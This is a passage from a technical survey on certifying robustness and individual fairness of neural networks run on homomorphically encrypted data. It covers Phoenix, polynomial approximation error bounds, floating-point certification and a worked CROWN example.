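The encrypted runs used a machine with 64 processor cores. For MNIST, ten timed runs averaged 856 seconds: 37 for copying the input and adding noise, 662 for the network, 157 for ArgmaxHE and less than one for counting and testing. Each client also needs a one-time set-up of up to 15 minutes.

The network takes four times as long as ArgmaxHE, even though it uses far less of the depth. This is partly because CKKS operations take longer when many multiplications remain, and the network runs first, on ciphertexts large enough for the argmax that follows. When operations are counted at equal depth, the network needs only about twice as much computation as ArgmaxHE.

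The total time rises quickly as the network grows. Adding one layer raised it from 856 to 1,935 seconds, and doubling the width of the hidden layer instead raised it to 1,371. Doubling the size of the input added only 73 seconds, because the larger images still packed efficiently.

Without encryption, Cohen and colleagues certified a CIFAR-10 image in 15 seconds on one graphics card, using about 100,000 noisy copies and a 110-layer network. Phoenix takes 110 minutes with 72 copies and a three-layer network. Each copy therefore takes about 90 seconds instead of 0.15 milliseconds, roughly 600,000 times as long, though the hardware differs. At that speed, the bank cannot run enough copies to settle close votes, so Phoenix certifies an input only when the vote is very lopsided.

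### Later work

All these timings date from 2022. With bootstrapping as fast as Cerium's, a new version of Phoenix would not have to fit its whole computation into a single depth budget. That should allow deeper networks and more noisy copies, but running a deep network thousands of times per query would still take a lot of computation.

Researchers have also improved on ArgmaxHE. It needs about one comparison and one rotation per class, according to *Efficient Ranking, Order Statistics, and Sorting under CKKS* (2024). That is fine for classifying ten digits but far too slow for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

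Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SecPE*, find the maximum first and then compare every logit with it. To find it, they rotate the vector by one place and keep the larger of each pair, then repeat with rotations of two places, four, and so on. The number of sign evaluations grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, and for 256 values they measured a 20.8-fold speed-up over Phoenix. However, these evaluations must run one after another. Ten classes would need five in a row instead of two, which is feasible with bootstrapping but would have exceeded Phoenix's depth budget.

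SecPE also aims for robustness under encryption, but it does so by putting the same question to a language model with several differently worded prompts and adding up the scores. On adversarial versions of a sentiment task, its accuracy under encryption was 61.3%, compared with 53.8% for a single-prompt baseline. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on a fixed set of attacks, so their system gives no certificate.

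Avitan, Baruch and colleagues (2025) avoid comparisons in *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*. Their algorithm, CutMax, subtracts the mean from the logits, divides by a multiple of the standard deviation, adds 1 and raises the result to an odd power. Values above the mean grow and the others shrink. In one of their example settings, one round on the logits 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 gives the second slot 82% of the total. Three or four rounds are usually enough, and Avitan and colleagues report 24 to 35 times lower latency than earlier methods on language model outputs.

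Phoenix could not use this method without different settings or an extra step to push each vote closer to 0 or 1. In the four-logit example, the result levels off at about 97% with further rounds, which is good enough to pick a token. But if a bank adds up 128 votes of 0.97, the total is almost four votes too low, and the client can no longer round it to the correct count.

In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) present Arc, a system that adapts Phoenix's smoothing procedure to secure multi-party computation so that the parties can check a prediction after it is made. Clients keep a short cryptographic receipt that ties the prediction to the model and the input, and they can ask for an audit. Arc is designed to withstand malicious parties as long as at least one computing party is honest. Lycklama and colleagues list Phoenix among the systems without such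 protection.

### Why the bank does the smoothing

Phoenix's privacy guarantee holds against a semi-honest server and a semi-honest eavesdropper on the network, as long as the client does not send the raw decrypted numbers back to the bank, which the protocol never requires. Those numbers contain small CKKS errors that can leak information about the secret key.

Jovanović and colleagues keep the smoothing on the server mainly because of the active adversary on the client's side. A client who ran the test could choose too few samples or the wrong noise, by accident or on purpose.

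Phoenix is also meant to protect the model. Most earlier systems for encrypted inference return logits to the client, and logits make it much easier to reconstruct the network than class labels do. Phoenix runs ArgmaxHE on the server, so the client never sees the logits. Finally, the bank can change the noise or the radius without asking clients to update their software, and the client uploads one ciphertext instead of many noisy copies.

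These are good reasons from the bank's point of view, but the choice adds a lot of computation. If the client added the noise and counted the votes, the bank would only have to run the network, and the required depth would fall from 53 to about 5. The ciphertexts would also shrink, which weakens the argument about communication. The client would know that the noise was random and the count correct. It would have to trust the bank only to apply the same network to every copy, whereas in Phoenix it must also trust the bank with the noise, the count and the test.

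## Certifying individual fairness on encrypted inputs

Phoenix certifies individual fairness with the same encrypted pipeline it uses for robustness. The bank only has to change the noise and the required number of votes, because treating similar people alike is a kind of robustness with a different measure of distance.

### From similar people to a radius

The metric fairness inequality, $d_y(F(x), F(x')) \le L \cdot d_x(x, x')$, requires the same decision for any two people with $d_x(x, x') < 1/L$, because different decisions count as a difference of 1. To measure how different two people are, Jovanović and colleagues use

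$$d_x(x, x') = (x - x')^\top\, \Theta\, (x - x').$$

Here $\Theta$ is a symmetric positive definite matrix of weights. If it is diagonal, $d_x$ is a weighted sum of the squared differences in each attribute. The square root of $d_x$, written $\|x - x'\|_\Theta$, is a weighted straight-line distance.

Taking square roots turns the condition $d_x(x, x') < 1/L$ into a radius:

$$\|x - x'\|_\Theta < \sqrt{1/L} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad F(x) = F(x').$$

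This is local robustness at $x$ with radius $R = \sqrt{1/L}$, using the weighted distance.

For each attribute $i$, the threshold $\theta_i$ is the smallest difference that makes two otherwise identical people count as dissimilar. Phoenix puts the weight $1/\theta_i^2$ on the diagonal of $\Theta$ and sets $L = 1$, so the radius is 1.

Suppose the thresholds are 5 years of age and 10,000 in annual income. Two applicants who differ by 3 years and 6,000 are at distance $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.85$, so they must get the same decision. Two who differ by 4 years and 8,000 are at distance $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 1.13$, so the bank may treat them differently, even though each difference is below its threshold. To cover every combination of differences below the thresholds, a regulator would have to multiply the thresholds by $\sqrt{2}$, or by about 3.2 if there were ten attributes.

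### Stretching the noise

Dividing every attribute by its threshold puts age in units of 5 years and income in units of 10,000. The weighted distance becomes ordinary straight-line distance, so the smoothing theorem from the previous section applies unchanged. Noise with standard deviation 1 in the new units has a standard deviation of 5 years for age and 10,000 for income in the old ones. The bank therefore draws its noise from $\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$ with $\Sigma = \Theta^{-1}$ and requires a vote share above $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$. It draws the noise unencrypted, so scaling the noise differently for each attribute adds no encrypted computation.

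The bank can also use more noise and require fewer votes. With twice the noise, the same group of similar people lies within half a standard deviation, and the required share falls to $\Phi(0.5) \approx 0.69$. But the network then has to classify noisier records.

Jovanović and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.719, which includes the usual margin of 0.01 for near-ties. This corresponds to a radius of 0.55 standard deviations, so the noise should be about 1.8 times the similarity thresholds. Their appendix describes multiplying $\Sigma$ by a factor and dividing the radius by the same factor. Since $\Sigma$ contains squared standard deviations, the radius should shrink only by the square root of that factor. This may be loose wording, but if the code does the same, the guarantee covers only about 74% of each threshold.

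### The Adult experiment

The experiment used Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, and a two-layer network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The network was 81.6% accurate. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn less than $50,000, so a model that always predicted the lower income would be about 76% accurate and perfectly fair by this definition.

Phoenix issued a guarantee for 95.7% of inputs, including some it misclassified, and the bound $\xi$ on the chance of a false guarantee was 0.0014. A query took about 7 minutes, compared with 15 for MNIST. With only two classes, each vote takes one comparison, which cuts the multiplicative depth from 53 to 41. The records are also short enough to fit 1,024 noisy copies in one ciphertext, so a class needs only about 76% of the votes to pass. MNIST, with 128 copies, needed 87.5%.

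Near-ties between logits were more of a problem than for digits, because with two classes every near-tie is between the top two. In the simulation of the full test set, 29% of inputs had at least one near-tie among their noisy copies. The vote count was wrong for 1.6% of inputs, but the final decision matched the unencrypted one for 99.97% of inputs, since a near-tie can change only one vote in 1,024. In 100 real encrypted runs on deliberately difficult inputs, 58 had a near-tie and 5 had a wrong count, but all 100 final decisions matched. The bound $\xi$ stays low because the margin in the vote threshold covers inputs with only a few near-ties.

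The similarity thresholds were narrow, at 2 for age and 1 for education level. The Adult dataset records both in whole numbers, and the guarantee covers only distances strictly below 1 after scaling by these thresholds. A 40-year-old is therefore guaranteed the same answer as people aged 39 and 41 with the same education, but not as anyone one education level above or below. Wider thresholds would have required more noise or more votes, so the 95.7% figure is hard to interpret without knowing the thresholds.

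### Applicants near the cutoff

Suppose the smoothed classifier switches from "reject" to "approve" at an income of 50,000 for applicants of a certain age. If the similarity threshold for income is 10,000, no applicant of that age who earns between 40,000 and 60,000 should get a guarantee, because each is similar to someone on the other side of the cutoff.

As with robustness, every rule with a cutoff has this problem. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, point out that if the data form one connected region, the only yes-or-no rules that satisfy the definition everywhere give everyone the same answer. The original definition, from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) in *Fairness Through Awareness*, avoided this by allowing random decisions and requiring similar people to have similar probabilities of each outcome. Two applicants at distance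 0.1 could then have approval chances of 60% and 50%, but similar people can still get different results by luck.

Phoenix abstains instead, and Jovanović and colleagues suggest referring those clients to a human. But the guarantee does not cover who gets referred. An applicant earning 61,000 may get immediate approval while a very similar one earning 59,000 waits for a loan officer. Whether that is fair depends on how long the second applicant waits and how the officer decides.

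Abstentions could also be more frequent for one group, for example if its members more often have incomes near the cutoff. The Phoenix paper does not break them down by group. Its overall rate of 4.3% could reflect a rate of 15% in a group that makes up a tenth of applicants and 3.1% among everyone else. A bank could measure each group's rate on its own test data before deployment.

### Who decides who is similar

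Jovanović and colleagues say that a data regulator should set the thresholds and treat the choice as a separate problem. For their experiment, they chose the values themselves after looking at the attributes. Dwork and colleagues likewise expected a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organization to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. Phoenix is well suited to a public measure because the bank can send the thresholds to the client unencrypted, though the client still has to trust that the bank used them.

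The choice of thresholds should not be left to the bank, because narrower thresholds mean fewer abstentions. According to lecture notes from Duke University, any classifier is fair under some distance measure.

Finding a good measure is difficult, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still lists this as a frequent obstacle to using individual fairness in practice. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes asking a fair-minded human arbiter a limited number of questions about who is similar to whom and estimating the measure from the answers. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, objects that people share systematic biases, often without knowing it. Adding arbiters averages out random mistakes but not a prejudice that most of them hold. He suggests also checking results across groups, where such a bias is more likely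 to show.

### Sex, race and other categories

Adult also records sex and race, but the experiment used only continuous attributes, so neither was an input to the network. That guarantees the same answer for two people who differ only in sex, but it is weak protection because, as Dwork and colleagues warn, other data can encode a protected attribute so thoroughly that deleting it hides almost nothing.

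If the bank does use sex as an input, coded as 0 or 1, it could set that input's threshold to 2. Changing only sex then moves an applicant a distance of 0.5, and two people of different sexes still count as similar if their other differences give a distance below about 0.87. Race, with one 0-or-1 column per category, needs a threshold above $\sqrt{2}$, because moving from one category to another changes two columns. The method can't ignore an attribute completely, since that would take infinite noise. Gaussian noise also works poorly for categories, because it produces values such as 0.37 that no applicant has. For a two-valued attribute, the bank could instead run the whole procedure once with each value and require the same answer, which takes roughly twice the computation.

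Both approaches assume that protected attributes should make no difference. Fleisher argues that this gives up an advantage of the original idea, which could take group membership into account where fairness calls for it. In his example, a university treats a Black applicant with a test score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, because of bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Phoenix's list of thresholds cannot express this, because a difference in race can only add to the distance. A matrix $\Theta$ with off-diagonal entries could express it by letting a difference in race offset a difference in score. The smoothing theorem allows such matrices, and the bank would only have to draw correlated noise.

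### Fair to individuals, unequal between groups

Dwork and colleagues give an example in which similar people always get the same loan offer but the two groups fare very differently. Scaled to 1,000 people, the example has a minority of 100 and a majority of 900. A low-credit cluster contains 90 people from each group, and the other 820 people form a high-credit cluster far from the first. If the bank offers good terms only to the high-credit cluster, Phoenix could certify every decision, even though 90% of the majority and only 10% of the minority would get good terms.

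They also prove how large the gap in approval rates between two groups can get. The Earthmover distance between the groups is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move to make it look like the other. If decisions are randomized and all distances are at most 1, the largest gap that individual fairness permits equals the Earthmover distance. Individual fairness therefore ensures nearly equal rates only if the groups are similar under the chosen measure.

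A hostile lender can exploit the gap by replacing the worse offer with an insulting one, which drives away most of the minority and keeps most of the majority without treating any two similar people differently. To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues propose requiring equal rates between the groups and enforcing the similarity rule strictly only within each group. Across groups, the rule can be violated, but as little as possible.

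Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the two kinds of fairness are not fundamentally opposed, and Fleisher recommends using them together. A bank using Phoenix would need to measure group rates separately.

### Objections to the standard itself

A common criticism is that the definition is circular. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that nobody can say which people are similar without already having a view of what is fair. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) adds that similarity between people is inherently contested, and that papers on individual fairness tend to play this down. Dwork and colleagues had already argued that lenders and universities rank people with credit scores and grades, so publishing the measure at least opens it to debate. Fleisher accepts a more modest role for a distance measure. Once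 people have made their moral judgments, it collects those judgments in one place and helps find decisions that violate them.

Fleisher also argues that treating similar people alike is not enough for fairness. If the makers of a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending raised everyone's score by the same large amount, similar people would still get similar scores, but all of them would have a complaint. One could call this unjust rather than unfair, but Fleisher replies that if a college rejected every applicant, nobody would correct a candidate who called the treatment unfair. A bank could likewise overcharge every customer, though commercial interest would stop it from rejecting them all.

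Fleisher also objects that some values have no common scale. Suppose an admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire then raises her test score by 20 points, and the committee is still undecided. If distance from an ideal applicant were a single number, Bridget and Claire would have to be equally far away both before and after the improvement, even though it brought Claire closer. Fleisher considers using a partial ranking instead of numbers, but a ranking constrains decisions less and would not give Phoenix a radius to certify. The problem is probably less serious for loans, where the bank already reduces most attributes to a risk of default. Even so, the thresholds in the example equate 5 years with 10,000 of income, and that choice needs to be justified.

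Ben-David and colleagues criticize the definition for not identifying who was harmed. It counts two different decisions as unfair without registering which person was denied the loan. But they credit it with allowing unfairness to be proved from just two cases, such as a rejected applicant and a friend with a weaker record who got in. Encryption makes such a pair harder to find, because the bank sees no records and each client sees only their own. Two clients could still compare their results, or one client could resubmit a slightly altered record, though each query takes 7 minutes.

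## When the encrypted network differs from the certified one

Suppose the bank has computed a robustness certificate for its loan network on its own machines with ordinary software. It can't run that exact network under CKKS, because it has to replace every ReLU with a polynomial that is accurate only over a range fixed in advance. The client's answer therefore comes from a slightly different function than the one the certificate describes.

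Kern and colleagues write the encrypted output as

$$f_{\text{CKKS}}(x) = f(x) + e_\pi(x) + e_{\text{CKKS}}(x),$$

where $f$ is the original network, $e_\pi$ is the error from the polynomials and $e_{\text{CKKS}}$ is the noise from encryption. The polynomial error is the same every time the bank runs the same record. The encryption noise is random. Whether the certificate survives depends on how large the two can get together.

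### How much margin a certificate needs

Let $f_i(x')$ be the original network's logit for class $i$. Suppose the certificate shows that class $k$ leads every other class by at least $m$ on the whole region around the client's record:

$$f_k(x') - f_j(x') \ge m \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ in the region and all } j \ne k.$$

Suppose also that each encrypted logit $g_i(x')$ is within $e$ of $f_i(x')$ everywhere in that region. In the worst case, the errors lower the leader by $e$ and raise a rival by $e$, so

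$$g_k(x') - g_j(x') \ge \big(f_k(x') - e\big) - \big(f_j(x') + e\big) \ge m - 2e.$$

The encrypted network therefore gives the same class throughout the region whenever $m > 2e$.

With $m = 0.8$ and $e = 0.3$, the leader is still ahead by at least 0.2. With $e = 0.5$, the bound is −0.2 and the guarantee no longer holds. The certificate then can't rule out logits of 1.8 for "approve" and 1.0 for "reject" becoming 1.3 and 1.5, though this may well not happen.

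The bank can sometimes still certify a smaller region. Suppose "approve" leads by 2.0 at the record, and the lead falls by at most 4 per unit of distance. At a radius of 0.3 the margin is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, as above. An error of $e = 0.5$ can reduce the lead by up to 1.0, and the remaining 1.0 is enough to certify any radius below 0.25. Without the error, the bank could certify any radius below 0.5.

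The bound $e$ must hold over the whole region, so measuring the error at the client's record is not enough. The bank also needs to know the margin $m$, because a verdict of "robust" means only that $m$ is positive.

### Overflows

The best quadratic approximation to ReLU between −1 and 1 is $x^2/2 + x/2 + 1/16$, which stays within 1/16 of ReLU on that range. At −10, ReLU gives 0 and the polynomial gives about 45. If the next layer passes that value on unchanged to the same polynomial, the result is about 1,038, and one layer later it is about 539,000. Real systems use polynomials of much higher degree, which diverge even faster outside the range they were fitted on.

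CKKS numbers also wrap around a large modulus, so a value that grows past half the modulus corrupts the message. Kern and colleagues define an overflow event as any input that pushes at least one activation outside its expected range. A small violation can be harmless if the modulus leaves enough room, but when they ran a sample of overflowing digit images under encryption, all of them led to arithmetic errors. The bank can't detect these errors because it sees only ciphertexts, so they are noticed, if at all, when the client decrypts the answer.

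Designers usually choose the ranges by running the network on sample data and recording the smallest and largest values that reach each activation. Some then double the range to be safe. Kern and colleagues tested sampled ranges by using gradient descent to find small rotations and pixel changes to a normal image that push activations out of range.

On the larger of two CIFAR-10 networks, rotations of up to 17 degrees and pixel changes of up to 15/255 caused overflows for 46.7% of images from CIFAR-10.1, an independent test set in the same format. None overflowed without these alterations. An overflowing image gives no usable answer, so accuracy on the altered images could be at most 53.3%, compared with 77.3% on the original test data.

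The failure rate varied a lot between networks. The smaller CIFAR-10 network overflowed on only 0.1% of altered images. A network for home-equity credit decisions overflowed on three records, or 0.05%, even though the search could change each feature by 15% of its range.

Overflows can also happen without anyone searching for them. A digit classifier with ranges sampled from MNIST overflowed on 5.2% of unaltered images from USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. A bank could have the same problem when it opens a branch in a region whose applicants differ from its past customers.

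These tests gave every neuron its own sampled range. Most designs use one range for a whole layer, which is wider than most of its neurons need, so 46.7% may overstate the risk for those designs.

### From sampled ranges to certified ones

Certifying the ranges is circular, because a neuron's range depends on the polynomials in earlier layers, and the bank can't choose those polynomials until it knows their ranges.

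Manino, Magri and colleagues (2023) solve this in *Certified Private Inference on Neural Networks via Lipschitz-Guided Abstraction Refinement* with a method called LiGAR. It keeps the original ReLU and adds an unknown error between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ to its output. The analysis therefore covers any polynomial that stays within $\delta$ of ReLU, so ordinary verification methods can bound the ranges before anyone picks a polynomial.

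LiGAR then bounds how far the output can move:

$$|f(x) - f_\pi(x)| \le \sum_i L_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $f_\pi$ is the polynomial network, $\epsilon_i$ is the largest error at neuron $i$ and $L_i$ is the most that the rest of the network can magnify it. If $L_i = 5$, an error of 0.001 at that neuron uses 0.005 of the total allowance. The method divides the allowance among the neurons so that the sum of the polynomial degrees is as low as possible. It then repeats the analysis with a tighter $\delta$, and settles after 20 to 30 rounds.

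The bounds were very cautious. On an MNIST network with six layers of 256 neurons, Manino and colleagues allowed an output error of 0.01, and the largest error they observed was at least 100 times smaller. They didn't build the polynomials. The errors allowed for individual neurons were far below 0.001, and by LiGAR's somewhat pessimistic estimate, achieving an error of 0.001 between −4 and 4 requires a polynomial of degree 1,000. The usual fitting methods become unstable once the degree reaches the hundreds.

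In the same experiment, the ReLUs' behavior on sample images was a poor predictor of their behavior on nearby inputs. Across 1,000 sample images, 568 of the 1,536 ReLUs were always on or always off. When each pixel could vary by 0.01 around those images, only 24 still were, and at 0.1 none were.

*Certified Error Analysis of Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Networks* (Kern, Manino and Sinz, 2025) presents ZonoPoly, which computes the actual polynomial coefficients and proves tighter error bounds than LiGAR. But ZonoPoly works only for ReLU networks, and its bounds apply to the polynomial network rather than to a working CKKS program.

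The 2026 system from Kern and colleagues produces that program by working through the network one layer at a time. For example, if a first-layer neuron computes $1 + 2x_1 - 3x_2$ from two features between 0 and 1, its value lies between −2 and 3, so the system fits a polynomial to ReLU on that range. If the polynomial stays within 0.05 of ReLU there, the neuron's output lies between −0.05 and 3.05, and the system uses this new range to analyze the second layer. For larger networks, it computes these ranges with α-CROWN, a linear bound propagation tool.

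The resulting theorem is that no input in the agreed box (for example, all images with pixels between 0 and 1) can cause an overflow, even if an attacker chose it. The bank can't see whether an encrypted record is inside the box, so the theorem helps only if the client sends a valid record.

### How large the remaining error is

Even without overflows, the encrypted network can be inaccurate, so the bank still needs the bound $e$. Analysing the two networks separately would give a loose bound. If the bank knows only that both networks' outputs lie between 0 and 10, it has to use 10 as the bound, even if the outputs never differ by more than 0.1. Kern and colleagues therefore track the difference between the networks from layer to layer.

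This bound depends heavily on the activation function. ReLU has a corner at zero, which polynomials fit badly, so doubling the degree only about halves the error. GELU is a similar function without the corner, and the error in approximating it eventually shrinks exponentially as the degree rises. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, going from degree 119 to 247 reduced the bound from 102 to 49 with ReLU and from 27 to 0.93 with GELU. A bank that already has a ReLU network would have to train a new one with GELU to get the smaller bound.

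Giving each neuron its own polynomial also helps, since neurons in the same layer can have very different ranges. A CKKS ciphertext holds one neuron per slot, and the bank multiplies it by a vector of coefficients anyway, so using a different coefficient in each slot takes essentially no extra time. With high-degree polynomials, this reduced the error at least 4.7-fold on a network that predicts when aircraft parts will wear out, and at least 18-fold on an MNIST network. Designing the circuit takes longer, because the fitting algorithm runs once per neuron instead of once per layer.

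The table gives the proven bound $e$ on the polynomial error for several networks, the margin a certificate would need, and the range of logits on sample data.

| Network | Activation | Degree | Bound $e$ | Margin needed, $2e$ | Logits on sample data | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | ReLU | 27 | 0.75 | 1.5 | −5.3 to 3.6 | 1 s |
| Home-equity credit | GELU | 27 | 0.000004 | 0.000008 | −4.5 to 2.9 | 1 s |
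| MNIST, four layers | ReLU | 119 | 2.93 | 5.9 | −32.0 to 19.7 | 39 s |
| MNIST, four layers | GELU | 119 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | −18.9 to 25.0 | 39 s |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | ReLU | 247 | 49.1 | 98.2 | −16.2 to 14.7 | 119 s |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | GELU | 247 | 0.93 | 1.9 | −13.9 to 17.2 | 119 s |
| CIFAR-10, larger | GELU | 247 | 18.6 | 37.3 | −14.7 to 20.3 | 191 s |

Almost any certificate for the credit network with GELU would carry over to the encrypted network. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, no certificate would carry over on data like the sample, because the required margin of 37.3 exceeds the distance of 35 between the lowest and highest logits.

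The bounds are worst cases and typical errors are much smaller, so a network can have good test accuracy even when its bound is useless for certificates. With polynomials of degree 247, a ReLU version of the larger CIFAR-10 network had a bound of 111, but its accuracy was practically unchanged at 76.3%. The GELU version lost about two percentage points at the same degree and twelve at degree 119.

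The networks in these experiments have between 64 and 10,300 neurons, in fully connected and convolutional layers. Kern and colleagues trained them with a penalty on large weights, which keeps the ranges narrow. Queries took between half a second and about three minutes on an M5 Max processor. Deeper networks would need bootstrapping, which the system doesn't yet include, and the team expects its bounds to become loose for these networks.

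The bounds also leave out the encryption noise. In the experiments this noise was at most around $10^{-7}$ for MNIST and $10^{-4}$ for CIFAR-10, but it was measured only on sample data. A complete proof of $m > 2e$ would also need a bound on the noise, perhaps one that holds with a stated probability.

### The same gap without encryption

Even without encryption, the network a computer runs differs from the one in the proof. Most robustness proofs assume exact real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic and rounds after almost every operation. Zero-knowledge systems have a similar problem because they replace real numbers with scaled integers.

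Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier whose code is formally verified. As in the loan example, the certifier requires the lead at the record to exceed $L \cdot R$, where $L$ is the fastest the lead can fall and $R$ is the radius. Such rules usually overestimate $L$, but the resulting slack did not always absorb the rounding errors. Murray found points that the certifier declared robust even though another point within the certified distance got a different answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, the distances were far too small to matter in practice, but in 16-bit formats some were large enough to be meaningful.

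Murray's corrected rule is

$$\text{lead} - L \cdot R - (E_{\text{ctr}} + E_{\text{ball}}) > 0.$$

The first error term bounds the rounding error in the lead at the record, and the second bounds it at any other point in the region. Both are necessary because the certifier measures the lead in a run that already contains rounding errors.

The condition $m > 2e$ applies when the bank computes $m$ from the original network. If the client instead computes the lead from decrypted logits, that lead may be $2e$ too high, so the safe condition becomes $\text{lead} > L \cdot R + 4e$. In the loan example, with $e = 0.3$, a decrypted lead of 2.0 would support a radius of only 0.2, while the same lead computed on the original network would support 0.35.

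The correction rejected all of Murray's counterexamples. On MNIST, the certified share of ordinary images fell only from 95.7% to 95.5%. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Most of the lost certificates were probably true, but the worst-case rounding bound was too loose to confirm them. In 16-bit arithmetic, no test image got a certificate.

Murray recovers part of the loss by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the actual error for each record. With this check, 25.6% of CIFAR-10 images were both correctly classified and certified, compared with 36.0% assuming exact arithmetic. A bank could do the same on its own test data before deployment, but not on an encrypted query, because it can't run the network on the unencrypted record.

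Murray's theory also assumes that activations add no rounding error. This is true of ReLU, which only compares a number with zero, but not of smooth functions such as GELU, so the theory does not cover the activation that works best under CKKS. The bounds for CKKS networks also depend on ordinary numerical software, since Kern and colleagues assume that the eigenvalues they compute to check their polynomials are correct.

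For randomized smoothing, Voráček and Hein provide a sound procedure for inputs with a limited set of values, such as pixels with 256 brightness levels. It takes essentially no extra time and assumes only a source of fair coin flips. A bank would still have to adapt it to CKKS, where encryption slightly changes the input.

### Why Gaussian noise breaks a fixed range

Phoenix avoids the polynomial error by certifying the polynomial network itself. The network uses a quadratic activation from training onwards, so there is no original ReLU network for its answers to differ from. Randomized smoothing works as well with a polynomial classifier as with any other. The encryption noise and the range condition on the logits remain.

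This approach is hard to extend to deep networks. Manino and colleagues note that low-degree activations work only in shallow networks, because training becomes unstable as layers are added. A deeper version of Phoenix would probably need high-degree polynomials with fixed ranges, which are hard to combine with Gaussian noise.

The certified ranges for MNIST cover images with pixels between 0 and 1. Phoenix adds noise with standard deviation 0.5 to every pixel. A mid-grey pixel is the most likely to stay between 0 and 1, and it does so only 68% of the time. The chance that all 784 pixels stay in that range is at most about $10^{-130}$, so a proof for images in that range covers practically none of the noisy copies the bank runs through the network.

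A larger box would solve most of this. Gaussian noise has no maximum, but it exceeds six standard deviations only about twice in a billion draws. If the bank certifies its ranges for pixels between −3 and 4, the chance that any pixel in any of the 160 noisy copies falls outside is at most about 0.00025. The bank can add this probability to Phoenix's error bound, which is 0.0028 for MNIST.

But the larger box makes the polynomials less accurate. At a fixed degree, the error of the best polynomial approximation to ReLU grows in proportion to the width of the range it covers. The new box is seven times as wide, so errors in the first layer could be about seven times as large, and the ranges in later layers would widen too. If the bank certifies the polynomial network directly, as Phoenix does, this reduces accuracy but doesn't invalidate the certificate. If it wants the certificate to apply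 to a smoothed version of the original network, it also has to allow for every noisy copy whose top two logits are within $2e$ of each other, since the polynomials could change that copy's vote.

Another option is noise with a maximum. Jovanović and colleagues point out that smoothing also works with uniform noise between $-\eta$ and $\eta$. If the leading class has a vote share above $\tau$, the certified radius is

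$$R = 2\eta\,(\tau - 0.5),$$

where distance is now the sum of the changes to all features. With $\eta = 1$, every noisy pixel is certain to lie between −1 and 2, so certified ranges for that box cover every copy. The bank could also compute a guaranteed range for the logits, where Phoenix estimates one from attacked images, although the guaranteed range might be much wider.

The guarantee is weaker against changes spread over many pixels. For $\tau = 0.76$, the radius is 0.52, so the guarantee covers a change to one pixel of about half its range, but changes to all 784 pixels of only 0.0007 each. Phoenix's Gaussian certificate covers changes of 0.012 to every pixel.

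Running time is another obstacle to combining the two systems. Kern and colleagues' layout for layers of 256 neurons fills all 65,536 slots of a ciphertext, so the bank could not pack many noisy copies together as Phoenix does. Each pass through the four-layer MNIST network takes 39 seconds, so 160 copies would take about 1.7 hours.

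## Computing a robustness certificate with model and input both secret

Computing a margin like $m$ in the previous section ordinarily requires one party to know both the weights and the record at the center of the region. When the record belongs to a client, no party knows both. In SecureCROWN, which Song and colleagues built for this case, the bank and the client run a verification algorithm together under 2PC. The client learns a lower bound on the margin, and the bank learns nothing.

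The algorithm is a version of CROWN, a form of linear bound propagation that Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced for unencrypted networks in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018).

### Bounding a network with straight lines

If a network consisted only of weighted sums, its margin would be a linear function of the record, and finding the lowest value over a box of inputs would be easy. ReLU makes the margin nonlinear, so CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines to get linear bounds on the margin.

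Suppose a neuron's input $z$ lies between −1 and 3. The line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, (−1, 0) and (3, 3), has slope 3/4 and stays above the curve. The line with the same slope through the origin stays below it. So

$$0.75z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; 0.75z + 0.75 \qquad \text{for } -1 \le z \le 3.$$

For any interval from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the slope is $u/(u-l)$ and the upper line is higher than the lower one by $-l$ times the slope. If the whole interval is positive, ReLU returns $z$ unchanged, and if it is all negative, ReLU returns 0. Neither case needs an approximation, so only neurons that could be either on or off make the bounds looser.

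Now take a loan network with two features and two hidden neurons, $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$. The logit for "approve" is $\text{ReLU}(z_1) + 2.5$ and the logit for "reject" is $\text{ReLU}(z_2)$. The client's record is (1, 0), and each feature may change by up to 1. Both hidden neurons then have inputs between −1 and 3. The margin is

$$M = \text{ReLU}(z_1) - \text{ReLU}(z_2) + 2.5,$$

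which is 2.5 at the record itself. For a lower bound on $M$, CROWN replaces the first ReLU with its lower line. It replaces the second with its upper line, because that ReLU counts against approval:

$$M \ge 0.75z_1 - (0.75z_2 + 0.75) + 2.5 = 0.75(z_1 - z_2) + 1.75.$$

The next backward step writes the bound in terms of the input features. Since $z_1 - z_2 = 2x_2$, the bound becomes $1.5x_2 + 1.75$, which has a minimum of 0.25 at $x_2 = -1$. This is positive, so the model outputs "approve" for every record in the box.

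This works because it goes all the way back to the features. A cruder method would take the worst case of each neuron separately, 0 for the first and 3 for the second, and get 0 − 3 + 2.5 = −0.5. But the first neuron can't be at −1 while the second is at 3, because $x_1$ would have to be both 0 and 2.

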